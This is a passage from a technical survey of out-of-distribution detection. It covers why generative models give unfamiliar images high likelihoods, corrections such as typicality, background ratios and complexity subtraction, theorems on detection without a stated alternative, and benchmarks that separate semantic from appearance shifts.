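A tiny error can spoil this. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones with a true probability of zero. A model that moves slightly more than one ten-thousandth of its total probability to those 100 will assign each of them a higher probability than any familiar image. Its average log-likelihood on familiar images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, and it generates an unfamiliar image about once in 10,000 samples. Real image sets may differ in size far more than this. Dauncey and colleagues show that all of MNIST fits inside a set of smooth images that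 occupies about 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images. A model that spread a probability of just 10⁻¹⁶ evenly over that set would give its members a density of 10¹⁰⁰, compared with 1 for a uniform distribution over all images.

On this view, the typicality test succeeds because models wrongly give some unfamiliar images very high likelihoods, and the test compensates for this known error by flagging likelihoods that are too high.

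One possible source of the error is the single Gaussian that most models use as their base distribution. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that a flow must map this Gaussian onto data that may form separate clusters, and can assign too much likelihood to the gaps between them. They replaced the Gaussian with a mixture that has one component per class or cluster. In a toy example with two clusters, the average log-likelihood of points in the gap fell from −4.87 to −40.11. The mixture also lowered the likelihood of MNIST under models trained on trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. However, it requires labels or a clustering of the data. A model trained on a single class also still showed the original error, so gaps between clusters are not the only cause.

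Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) defend typicality in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They built another test on the idea, and argue from its success that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. A defender can also answer the coin example by naming an alternative, such as a two-headed coin. Getting 100 heads in a row is certain with that coin and has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ with the familiar one, so it makes sense to flag all heads and not an arbitrary sequence with 75 heads. But this justifies the test only for that alternative, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath insist that every detector needs a specified alternative.

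Their own account assumes that house numbers have zero probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution, which they acknowledge cannot be tested. The finding that models that fit better are not reliably better at detection doesn't settle whether the account is right either, because errors of the size in their example would hardly affect the usual measures of fit.

### Ratios against a background model

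Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to remove the part of the likelihood that carries no useful information. A model trained on DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria separated them from classes discovered later with an AUROC of only 0.626. Its likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be the same in familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. For models of FashionMNIST, the likelihood similarly depended on the proportion of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85.

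The method assumes that an input consists of a background part and a semantic part, generated independently, so that the likelihood is the product of the two. The researchers train a second model on corrupted copies of the training data, usually with 10–20% of the pixels or letters replaced at random. The corruption should destroy meaningful patterns but preserve the coarse statistics. The score is

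LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model and a low score indicates novelty. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

Suppose the main model gives a shirt a log-likelihood of −300 for its background and −900 for its shape, while the background model gives −300 and −1,100 (these numbers are invented). Both models give a handwritten digit −150 and −600. The digit has a higher total log-likelihood under the main model, −750 against −1,200, but its log-likelihood ratio is 0 and the shirt's is 200. Real scores followed this pattern, with digits close to 0 and clothing mostly positive.

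The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The improvement on DNA was smaller, to 0.755. The researchers chose the amount of corruption using other unfamiliar data, such as pictures of letters for the FashionMNIST model and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model, so the detector had some help from sample outliers, though not from those in the final test.

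The method can also worsen a score that already works. Kim applied it to ResFlow, a newer flow, with MNIST as the familiar data and FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.979, and the ratio had an AUROC of 0.087.

### Subtracting complexity

A simpler version needs no second network. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under Glow rose as the images became simpler. They then measured complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed image, which had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger with the likelihood for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone, with larger files treated as more likely to be out-of-distribution, had an AUROC of 0.077 on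 SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 for Glow's likelihood.

They therefore subtract the compressed length L(x) from the model's negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score indicates novelty. A lossless compressor defines a probability distribution in which each extra bit of compressed length halves the probability. S is therefore another likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose compressor in place of the background model.

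The next table applies the formula to Glow's published averages. The compressor lengths are invented.

| Images | Glow | Compressor A (invented) | S with A | Compressor B (invented) | S with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 4.50 | −1.04 | 5.00 | −1.54 |
| SVHN | 2.39 | 2.90 | −0.51 | 4.20 | −1.81 |

With compressor A, the house numbers in SVHN correctly score higher than CIFAR-10. Glow needs 1.07 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, but compressor A needs 1.60 fewer, which more than cancels the difference. Compressor B needs only 0.80 fewer, so CIFAR-10 still scores as more unusual than SVHN.

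In the experiments, the correction reached an AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with Glow, but only 0.765 with a smaller Glow model. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC depended on the compressor, as the example suggests. It was 0.997 with FLIF (the most modern of the three), 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

The correction assumes that how easily an image compresses says nothing about whether it is novel. It helps less when the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the familiar ones. With PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, the AUROC was 0.535 for CIFAR-100, and for a small version of ImageNet the correction lowered it from 0.642 to 0.589. (The paper's comparison with other methods makes typicality look worse than it is. It lists AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.14, but these figures match the shares of two-image batches that the typicality test flagged. The paper's own two-sided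 test on single images scored 0.845 against SVHN.)

### Why ratios help

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain both ratio methods with one identity. If inputs come from a distribution Q, the average negative log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

E_Q[−log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q‖P_θ) + H(Q)

The entropy H(Q) is the number of bits that even a perfect model of Q would need. The KL divergence is the number of extra bits that P_θ needs because it differs from Q. A detector should respond to the divergence, but the likelihood also depends on the entropy, which is low for simple images.

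Nobody knows how the bits for photographs divide between entropy and divergence, because entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. For illustration, suppose CIFAR-10's 3.46 bits are 3.36 of entropy and 0.10 of divergence, and SVHN's 2.39 bits are 1.39 of entropy and 1.00 of divergence. The divergence is then ten times larger for SVHN's house numbers than for the model's training data, yet the model still assigns the house numbers a higher likelihood. The split also explains why the failure goes in one direction only. When a model is trained on the simpler data set, the other set has both higher entropy and higher divergence, so the model assigns it a lower likelihood.

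A ratio subtracts the cost under a reference model R, which includes the same entropy. On average, the corrected score is

E_Q[S(x)] = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(Q‖R)

The corrected score no longer includes the entropy, but it still includes the reference model's misfit. Under the invented split, compressor A uses 1.14 bits more than necessary on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 on SVHN. Glow's divergence is 0.90 higher for SVHN, which exceeds the compressor's difference of 0.37, so the score ranks the two datasets correctly. Compressor B uses 1.64 and 2.81 bits more than necessary, and this difference of 1.17 is larger than 0.90, so the ranking is wrong. Something similar may explain the poor result with JPEG2000, though nobody has measured it.

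The identity also shows a weakness of typicality, which accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not that of the incoming data. Unfamiliar images with 1.96 bits of entropy and 1.50 bits of divergence would look typical, because the two add up to 3.46 bits.

The entropy account still needs estimation error as part of the explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the two data sets have no images in common and the model is perfect, the divergence is infinite and the unfamiliar images get zero likelihood. Real models don't behave this way, so imperfect fit may well be part of the cause.

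### Repairs from 2023 to 2026

Some later work applies the older corrections to newer models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a complexity-corrected ratio to diffusion models and reports results comparable to those of the best generative detectors. A 2024 method by Kamkari and colleagues, which Kim groups with the complexity corrections, combines the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining plausible under the model, so it is lower for an image of a plain wall than for one of a forest. The method therefore also assumes that a high likelihood is weaker evidence that an image is in-distribution when the image is simple.

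Dauncey and colleagues replace the likelihood with its gradient, which indicates how much a training step on an image would change the model's parameters. They expect small gradients for familiar images because training has fitted the model to such data. For every layer, they measure the size of the gradient, learn its usual range from held-out familiar images, and flag images whose gradient sizes are improbable.

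Another advantage of the gradient is that, unlike the likelihood, it does not depend on how the image is encoded. Switching from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed the likelihoods of 20 CIFAR-10 images by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, comparable to the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On that pair, the gradient method slightly outperformed typicality with Glow, at 0.875 against 0.860 for single images. With a diffusion model, it did much worse than typicality, at 0.557 against 0.901.

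The February 2026 method by Kim starts from the entropy account and adds noise to raise the entropy of unfamiliar images. To estimate how unfamiliar each image is, the method compares it with stored training images, using the features of a classifier trained on ImageNet. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where λ is the highest similarity found, and computes the flow's likelihood. With α at 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.02 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.12 for one with a similarity of 0.70.

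Kim tested this method and the older corrections on the same flow. The table shows AUROCs for four of the ten data set pairs, with the familiar set first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | FashionMNIST, MNIST | MNIST, FashionMNIST | CelebA, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.026 | 0.880 | 0.979 | 0.582 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.770 | 0.969 | 0.608 |
| Background ratio | 0.851 | 0.972 | 0.087 | 0.183 |
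| Complexity subtracted | 0.794 | 0.881 | 0.341 | 0.574 |
| Similarity-scaled noise | 0.992 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The new method does best overall among the scores that use the flow, but the similarity λ alone (last row), without any generative model, does at least as well on all four pairs. Feeding the flow noise of the chosen strength without the image also works about as well. Most of the detection must therefore come from the ImageNet classifier.

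Kim also tried artificial similarity scores that separated familiar from unfamiliar data only moderately well, with SVHN as familiar and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. The method scored 0.816 and similarity alone scored 0.759, so the flow helped. But the plain likelihood had already scored 0.997 on that pair, so adding the poor similarity scores made detection worse. In a test on altered MNIST digits, the method detected fog, which is only a surface shift, almost perfectly, but it detected rotation with an AUROC of only 0.618.

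For speech, Cao and colleagues examine only how a continuous flow moves the part of a recording that contains one sound, and treat the rest as context. This requires knowing beforehand which part might be novel.

### What the repairs tell a detector to ignore

Each of these corrections assumes something about what should not count as novelty. A background model removes the effect of whatever survives random corruption, and a compressor removes the effect of simplicity. The ImageNet classifier leaves out differences that its features don't capture. Typicality assumes the least, because it flags likelihoods that are either unusually high or unusually low, but it still misses any difference that leaves the likelihood unchanged.

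A correction that suits one task can be wrong for another. If a dirty camera lens blurs every picture, a detector should flag the loss of detail, and subtracting complexity could remove much of that signal. When researchers designed these corrections, they already knew from the 2018 experiments that smooth, simple images were the problem. Without such examples, a designer would have to decide what to discount before seeing the detector's errors.

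## Theorems on detection without a stated alternative

Every correction to the likelihood score works on some kinds of novelty and fails on others. Several theorems show that a better score could not have avoided this. Most of them set aside the usual practical difficulties by assuming that the detector has either a perfect model of the familiar data or as many training examples as it needs. But the detector is not told which novel inputs it should find.

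### No score beats chance against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treat detection as a statistical test on one input at a time. A function φ turns the input x into a single number, and the detector raises an alarm if that number falls in a chosen range. The function may use the exact distribution P of the familiar data. They prove that, unless the score identifies the input completely, there is a different distribution Q for which

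Pr(alarm | x from Q) = Pr(alarm | x from P)

whatever range triggers the alarm. The detector flags inputs from Q exactly as often as familiar ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The proof constructs Q by grouping the possible inputs by score and moving probability between members of at least one group, while keeping each group's total probability the same. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, and the detector's decision depends only on the score.

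A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose an animal shelter's camera normally photographs six breeds, and something may go wrong with the feed.

| Breed | Familiar data | Rare breeds only | Mostly tabbies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Siamese | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Beagle | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Poodle | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Persian | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Greyhound | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| **Flagged by a detector for unlikely breeds** | 20% | 100% | 20% |
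| **Flagged by a detector for tabbies** | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The detector for unlikely breeds scores each picture by its probability under the familiar data and flags Persians and greyhounds. It catches every picture in the feed of rare breeds. It does no better than chance on the feed of tabbies, where 80% of pictures score 0.2 and 20% score 0.1, as in the familiar data. Collecting more pictures doesn't help if the detector keeps only their scores, because the tabby feed and the familiar data have the same distribution of scores. Counting tabbies would reveal the problem quickly, but a detector that flags tabbies misses every picture in the feed of rare breeds.

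Zhang and colleagues give a continuous example with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. One alternative flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have different signs, which moves (0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, 0.8). Another moves every point onto the diagonal at the same distance from the centre, which moves the same point to about (0.71, 0.71). The three distributions look very different when plotted, but their log densities under the Gaussian have identical distributions. The typicality test fails on them too, because it computes its score from the log density.

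*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that several different alternatives can share one distribution of scores, so a detector that uses only this score can't distinguish between them either. Adding a second statistic can separate some of them, but the same construction works against any list of statistics that gives different inputs the same values.

The construction doesn't work against a score that gives every input a different value, but using such a score helps little. Once someone has chosen which scores raise an alarm, removing all the flagged inputs from the familiar data leaves an alternative that the detector never flags. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible Q, but a guarantee remains possible for a named Q or for a restricted family, such as inputs that could never occur in the familiar data.

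### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so its value depends on the scale used to describe the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this dependence should not affect which inputs count as anomalies. Their principle is that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector should flag the same inputs after any continuous, invertible change of representation. Such a change loses no information, and a perfect classifier would satisfy this principle.

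Density-based detectors fail it. By the change-of-variables formula that also gives a flow its likelihood, the density after a change of coordinates f is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Stretching the space around x therefore lowers the density there. In one dimension, f can be the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x. The slope of F at x is the density p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere, and a detector based on density cannot rank points. Typicality also fails, because every point has exactly the average log density.

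Suppose darts land evenly over a disc of radius 1, and r is a dart's distance from the centre. Larger distances are more common because there is more area farther out. The distance r has density 2r and cumulative distribution function F(r) = r². The next table compares a dart near the centre with one near the edge, with each dart's distance recorded in three ways.

| Recorded quantity | Density at r = 0.1 | Density at r = 0.9 | Less likely dart |
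|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.2 | 1.8 | The one near the centre |
| r² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| r³ | 6.67 | 0.74 | The one near the edge |

All three densities are exactly correct, and anyone can convert one recorded quantity into another. In more dimensions, the same flattening works one coordinate at a time, using each coordinate's distribution given the previous ones.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density at x equals s(x). Their construction stretches only the last coordinate, by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point.

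Requiring the representation to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this in two or more dimensions. They show that a transformation can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof flattens the distribution, rotates a small region so that the two points change places, and then reverses the flattening. The rotation preserves volume and fades to nothing at the edge of the region, so the flat distribution stays flat. Knowing that a network's features are Gaussian and knowing the exact density is therefore not enough to identify anomalies.

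Such transformations may seem contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to defeat a detector. But cameras and image formats also transform data in ways that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. In their example, which uses ordinary colour values, nearly all pixels in an image are shades close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the near-black shades occupy 1,000 times the volume of colour space that white does, so the two have equal densities, and a detector that relies on density flags only the dark grey.

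The level of detail also matters. In an example from Li and colleagues, a dataset contains 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model of breeds gives each dog breed a probability of about 0.05% and each cat breed 5%, so a dog looks 100 times as unusual as a cat. If the aim is to notice other animals, the model should describe only the categories "dog" and "cat", but choosing that level of detail requires knowing the aim.

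This argument has a limit related to the dispute about typical sets. Zhang and colleagues object that reparametrisation can't hide inputs that lie outside the familiar distribution altogether, because a point with zero density has zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh assume instead that the density is positive everywhere, and reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make it so. The change-of-variables formula also doesn't apply to discrete data, where each value has a probability instead of a density, but the probability of a sentence depends on a similar choice of how to divide it into tokens.

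### The missing half of the ratio

A detector should ideally report the probability that an input is novel. If a fraction π of incoming inputs are novel, with density q, and the rest are familiar, with density p, Bayes' rule gives

P(novel | x) / P(familiar | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [q(x) / p(x)]

Li and colleagues point out that a generative model supplies only p(x), which alone gives no information about the ratio of the two densities. Unlike p(x), the ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

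Le Lan and Dinh therefore consider density ratios more promising than plain densities, although a ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Plain density scoring also relies on a guess, because it ranks inputs as a ratio would if anomalies were distributed uniformly, and what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates. Scoring darts by the density of r implicitly tests for darts whose distances from the centre are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would put more of them near the centre than usual. Scoring them by the density of r² tests for darts spread evenly over the disc, which is how the familiar darts land.

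The ratio explains why a badly wrong model detected novel data better than the correct one in Li and colleagues' example with normal distributions centred at 0 and 2. The log of q(x)/p(x) is 2x − 2, so the best detector flags large values of x. The ratio is about 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2, but the correct model assigns both points the same density.

As the model's centre μ moves towards minus infinity, its ranking approaches the ideal one for detection, but its density estimate becomes arbitrarily bad, because the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is μ²/2.

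| Model of the familiar data | KL divergence | AUROC, novel data at 2 | AUROC, novel data at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Centred at −10 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

In the last column, the novel data are centred at −2 instead. The badly wrong model now does far worse than guessing, while the correct one does as well as before. A correct density model can therefore be a reasonable compromise when novelty might come from either side, but expecting novelty from either side is also an assumption about the alternatives.

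Zhang and colleagues derive the general rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which thresholding the ratio of p to q catches the largest possible share of a known alternative at any given false positive rate. If a detector must use a model's density as its score, the ideal model's density is therefore proportional to p/q, wherever that can be normalised, and generally differs from p.

They also produced the effect with images. They took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The smaller model fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA faces slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true density).

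Supplying the alternative during training can help much more. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST images while lowering that of MNIST images. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of the FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. However, the detector had been trained on the same kind of images it was meant to detect.

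### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether an algorithm could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. The paper extends their 2022 conference paper. They start with a set of situations that the algorithm must be ready for, each consisting of a familiar distribution, a novel distribution and a mixing proportion. Detection is learnable if some algorithm A, trained on a sample S of n familiar examples, satisfies

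E[R(A(S))] − min R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

in every situation in the set. Here R is the error rate on the mixture of familiar and novel inputs, and the minimum (strictly, an infimum) is over all the classifiers h that the algorithm may choose from. The important condition is that a single bound ε(n) must cover every situation.

If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where the available classifiers offer no real choice about what to flag. This is because familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Suppose a region contains half of the familiar inputs and all of the novel ones. If 10% of incoming inputs are novel, accepting the region causes errors on 10% of inputs and flagging it causes errors on 45%. If 90% are novel, accepting it causes errors on 90% and flagging it on only 5%. The better choice changes with the share of novel inputs,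 but the training data don't, because they contain only familiar inputs.

Measuring performance by AUROC removes the dependence on the mixing proportion, but the best ranking still depends on the alternative. One alternative might consist entirely of a point a, and another entirely of a point b, where both points also occur in the familiar data. The best ranking for each alternative puts its own point last, and the familiar examples give no reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

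Forbidding overlap still does not make detection learnable in general. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping situations if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, provided the network is large enough. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result guarantees little for training sets of realistic size.

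A nearest-neighbour detector can learn to separate novel inputs from familiar ones if every novel input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one and all inputs lie in a bounded region. Fang and colleagues identify this case with far-OOD detection, where the novel images differ in both content and style, such as handwritten digits shown to a CIFAR-10 model. They leave open whether detection is feasible for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, when these overlap with it. They conclude that one should not expect a single algorithm to work in every case.

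Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires a number of examples, fixed in advance, that is enough to reach a given accuracy in all situations. The non-uniform version lets the algorithm keep drawing examples until it has enough, and the number can depend on the familiar distribution. Their results for data in two or more dimensions follow.

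| What the designer may assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data lie in a region of known, limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar or novel density changes smoothly at a known rate | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No | No |
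| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and familiar data with a density | Yes | No, even with the limit on size |

The algorithm for the second row draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and flags everything outside the balls. No novel input can fall inside a ball, so the false negative rate is zero from the start, and the false positive rate falls as more examples cover the familiar region. With τ = 1 and training examples at 2 and 3.5 on a line, the detector accepts values from 1 to 4.5. It flags a familiar value of 7 until it gets a training example within 1 of 7.

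No radius is guaranteed to be safe unless the gap between familiar and novel inputs is known. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a fraction α of inputs are novel, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. With 10% novel inputs, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%. Their proof uses classifiers that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, and a finite set of familiar examples cannot reveal which number to exclude. This family of classifiers is simple enough to learn easily in ordinary supervised learning, so the result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that such simplicity is enough for detecting novel inputs.

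### Different causes, identical data

The results so far assume that the familiar distribution stays fixed. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers a detector that updates its threshold on unlabelled data as conditions change, and proves that it cannot always distinguish harmless drift from contamination. Suppose 5% of familiar scores originally exceed the threshold. In one scenario, 10% of new inputs are contamination, with scores distributed like that top 5%. In the other, all inputs are familiar, but their scores have drifted upwards. In both scenarios, 14.5% of inputs now exceed the old threshold, and the full distributions of scores are identical.

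Any procedure that receives only these scores must choose its threshold in the same way whether the cause is harmless drift or contamination. If the cause is drift, returning to a 5% false positive rate means raising the threshold until it flags only 5 of every 14.5 high scores. If the cause is contamination, the raised threshold catches only about 34% of it. Choosing correctly requires information beyond the unlabelled scores.

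Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a similar result about the factors that generate data. Researchers often assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate the images in a dataset. A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor. The theorem is that if the factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) are independent and d is at least 2, then infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

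The proof uses the same flattening as the dart example. It applies each factor's cumulative distribution function to make the factor uniform, converts the uniform values to standard Gaussians, rotates them, and then reverses the first two steps. A rotation leaves the distribution of independent standard Gaussians unchanged. If size and brightness are already two such Gaussians, then

u = (size + brightness)/√2 and v = (size − brightness)/√2

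are also independent standard Gaussians. A world in which size and brightness are the separate factors and one in which u and v are can produce exactly the same images. An algorithm that sees only the images cannot determine which description is correct, however many it sees.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets whose factors they knew. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in how well models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no consistent relationship with success. Settings that had worked on another dataset, judged by the same measure, matched or beat a random choice in 59.3% of trials. So even when a good run existed, the researchers found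 no reliable way to recognise it without labels.

### What would justify an assumption

These theorems all concern worst cases, and the alternatives that defeat a detector may never occur in practice. Locatello and colleagues note that, despite their own result, real data may have structure that a suitable algorithm could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the correct solution. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real distributions and benchmarks have favourable properties. This argument is sound, but it rests on an empirical claim about which alternatives occur, not a mathematical guarantee, and that claim needs its own evidence.

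Researchers can test whether familiar and novel inputs are separable, at least for known kinds of novelty. To estimate the best that any detector using a model's features could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of ImageNet images and of images from classes outside ImageNet. Even with their largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the classifier scored more than 5 percentage points below a perfect AUROC. A nonlinear classifier might do better, but this result does not support assuming that those features cleanly separate familiar from novel inputs.

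In a second test, tuning a detector for one kind of novelty did not always help it detect another. When Li and colleagues chose the most useful feature directions for each novel dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one of their models, the directions that helped most with unfamiliar ImageNet classes made detection worse on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist. They also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

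Good evidence for an assumption would therefore come from testing the detector on kinds of novelty that were not used to design it and that differ from those that were. Success on many such kinds would make success more plausible on another that arises in a similar way. This evidence is weakest when someone is trying to avoid detection, because an adversary who can choose the input has a strong incentive to look for the worst case. Le Lan and Dinh warn that their construction gives bad actors a way to manipulate a density-based detector without changing the model.

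## Benchmarks that separate new classes from new appearance

For years the standard benchmarks could not show whether a detector's assumptions hold in practice, because they counted any image from another dataset as novel. A detector could do well by responding to a different camera or background. Since 2019 several groups have built tests in which the class changes while the appearance stays roughly the same, or the reverse. Most of these tests concern detectors that compute their scores from an ordinary image classifier.

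### Scores from a classifier

A classifier computes features, the activations of its last hidden layer, and then converts them into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A detector can compute its score from the features, the logits or the probabilities.

The maximum softmax probability comes from the classifier's last stage, which turns logits into probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier gives one photograph logits of 10 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", and another logits of 3 and 1. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so both photographs get a probability of 0.88 for "cat". The maximum logit is 10 for the first and 3 for the second, so a detector that uses it rates the second as more likely to be novel. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends the maximum logit because unfamiliar classes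 tend to produce features of smaller magnitude, and the softmax discards much of that information.

Other detectors measure distances between features. With a classifier, the Mahalanobis detector usually uses a separate mean for each known class, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean.

A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest training examples, and ViM combines features with logits. These scores depend on what the classifier has learned to represent, and it was trained only to tell its own classes apart.

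### Why unrelated datasets make detection look easy

In older benchmarks, researchers typically trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could reject random noise, house numbers or photographs of scenes. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, object that simple image statistics are enough to tell these from CIFAR-10 images. Even datasets of similar objects differ in how people gathered and processed the pictures, and a detector may respond to those differences. TinyImageNet, a popular choice of "novel" data, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so the benchmark counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts one of these dogs as familiar.

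They also point out that the task determines which changes are semantic. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that names the object in the foreground should still label it a bed.

They instead held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, trained a classifier on the other nine, and treated the held-out class as novel, so that all the images came from the same collection. They measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. A random detector would score about 10%, because a tenth of the test images are novel. The maximum softmax probability averaged 35%. It reached 49% when deer were the novel class but only 14% for automobiles, perhaps because the classifier mistook them for trucks, which it had been trained on.

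Closely related classes were even harder. When one of twelve hound breeds was held out, average precision was 24%, compared with 8% for guessing. When one of six kinds of spider was held out, it was 21%, compared with 17% for guessing.

Ahmed and Courville then trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. They hoped it would learn the shapes of objects and not just their textures. Average precision rose from 35% to 40%, and from 38% to 53% when cats were the novel class. Accuracy on the known classes also rose, from 96.0% to 96.8%. Hiding a random square near the centre of each training image instead raised accuracy to 96.3%, but average precision fell from 35% to 34%. That drop is too small to show that masking harms detection, but the result shows that a more accurate classifier isn't always a better detector.

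### Strong classifiers and similar unknowns

Classifiers that are more accurate on known classes are usually also better at detecting unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues trained three open-set methods on the field's standard benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones. They then compared a range of architectures on ImageNet, where the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. Among the ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of unknown class.

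Their explanation relies on calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In theory, networks with lower test error should be better calibrated, and so less confident when they are likely to be wrong. This makes the correlation plausible, but calibration concerns inputs from the known classes, so a calibrated network need not have low confidence on a class it has never seen.

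The correlation suggested that training the classifier better would improve detection. On TinyImageNet, the published AUROC was 0.577 for the softmax score and 0.793 for the best specialised method. Vaze and colleagues trained the plain classifier for longer, varied the training images more and softened the labels slightly. This raised the softmax score's AUROC to 0.827, and the maximum logit reached 0.830. One of the leading specialised methods reached 0.825 with similar training. Much of the field's apparent progress on detection could therefore have come from better classifiers.

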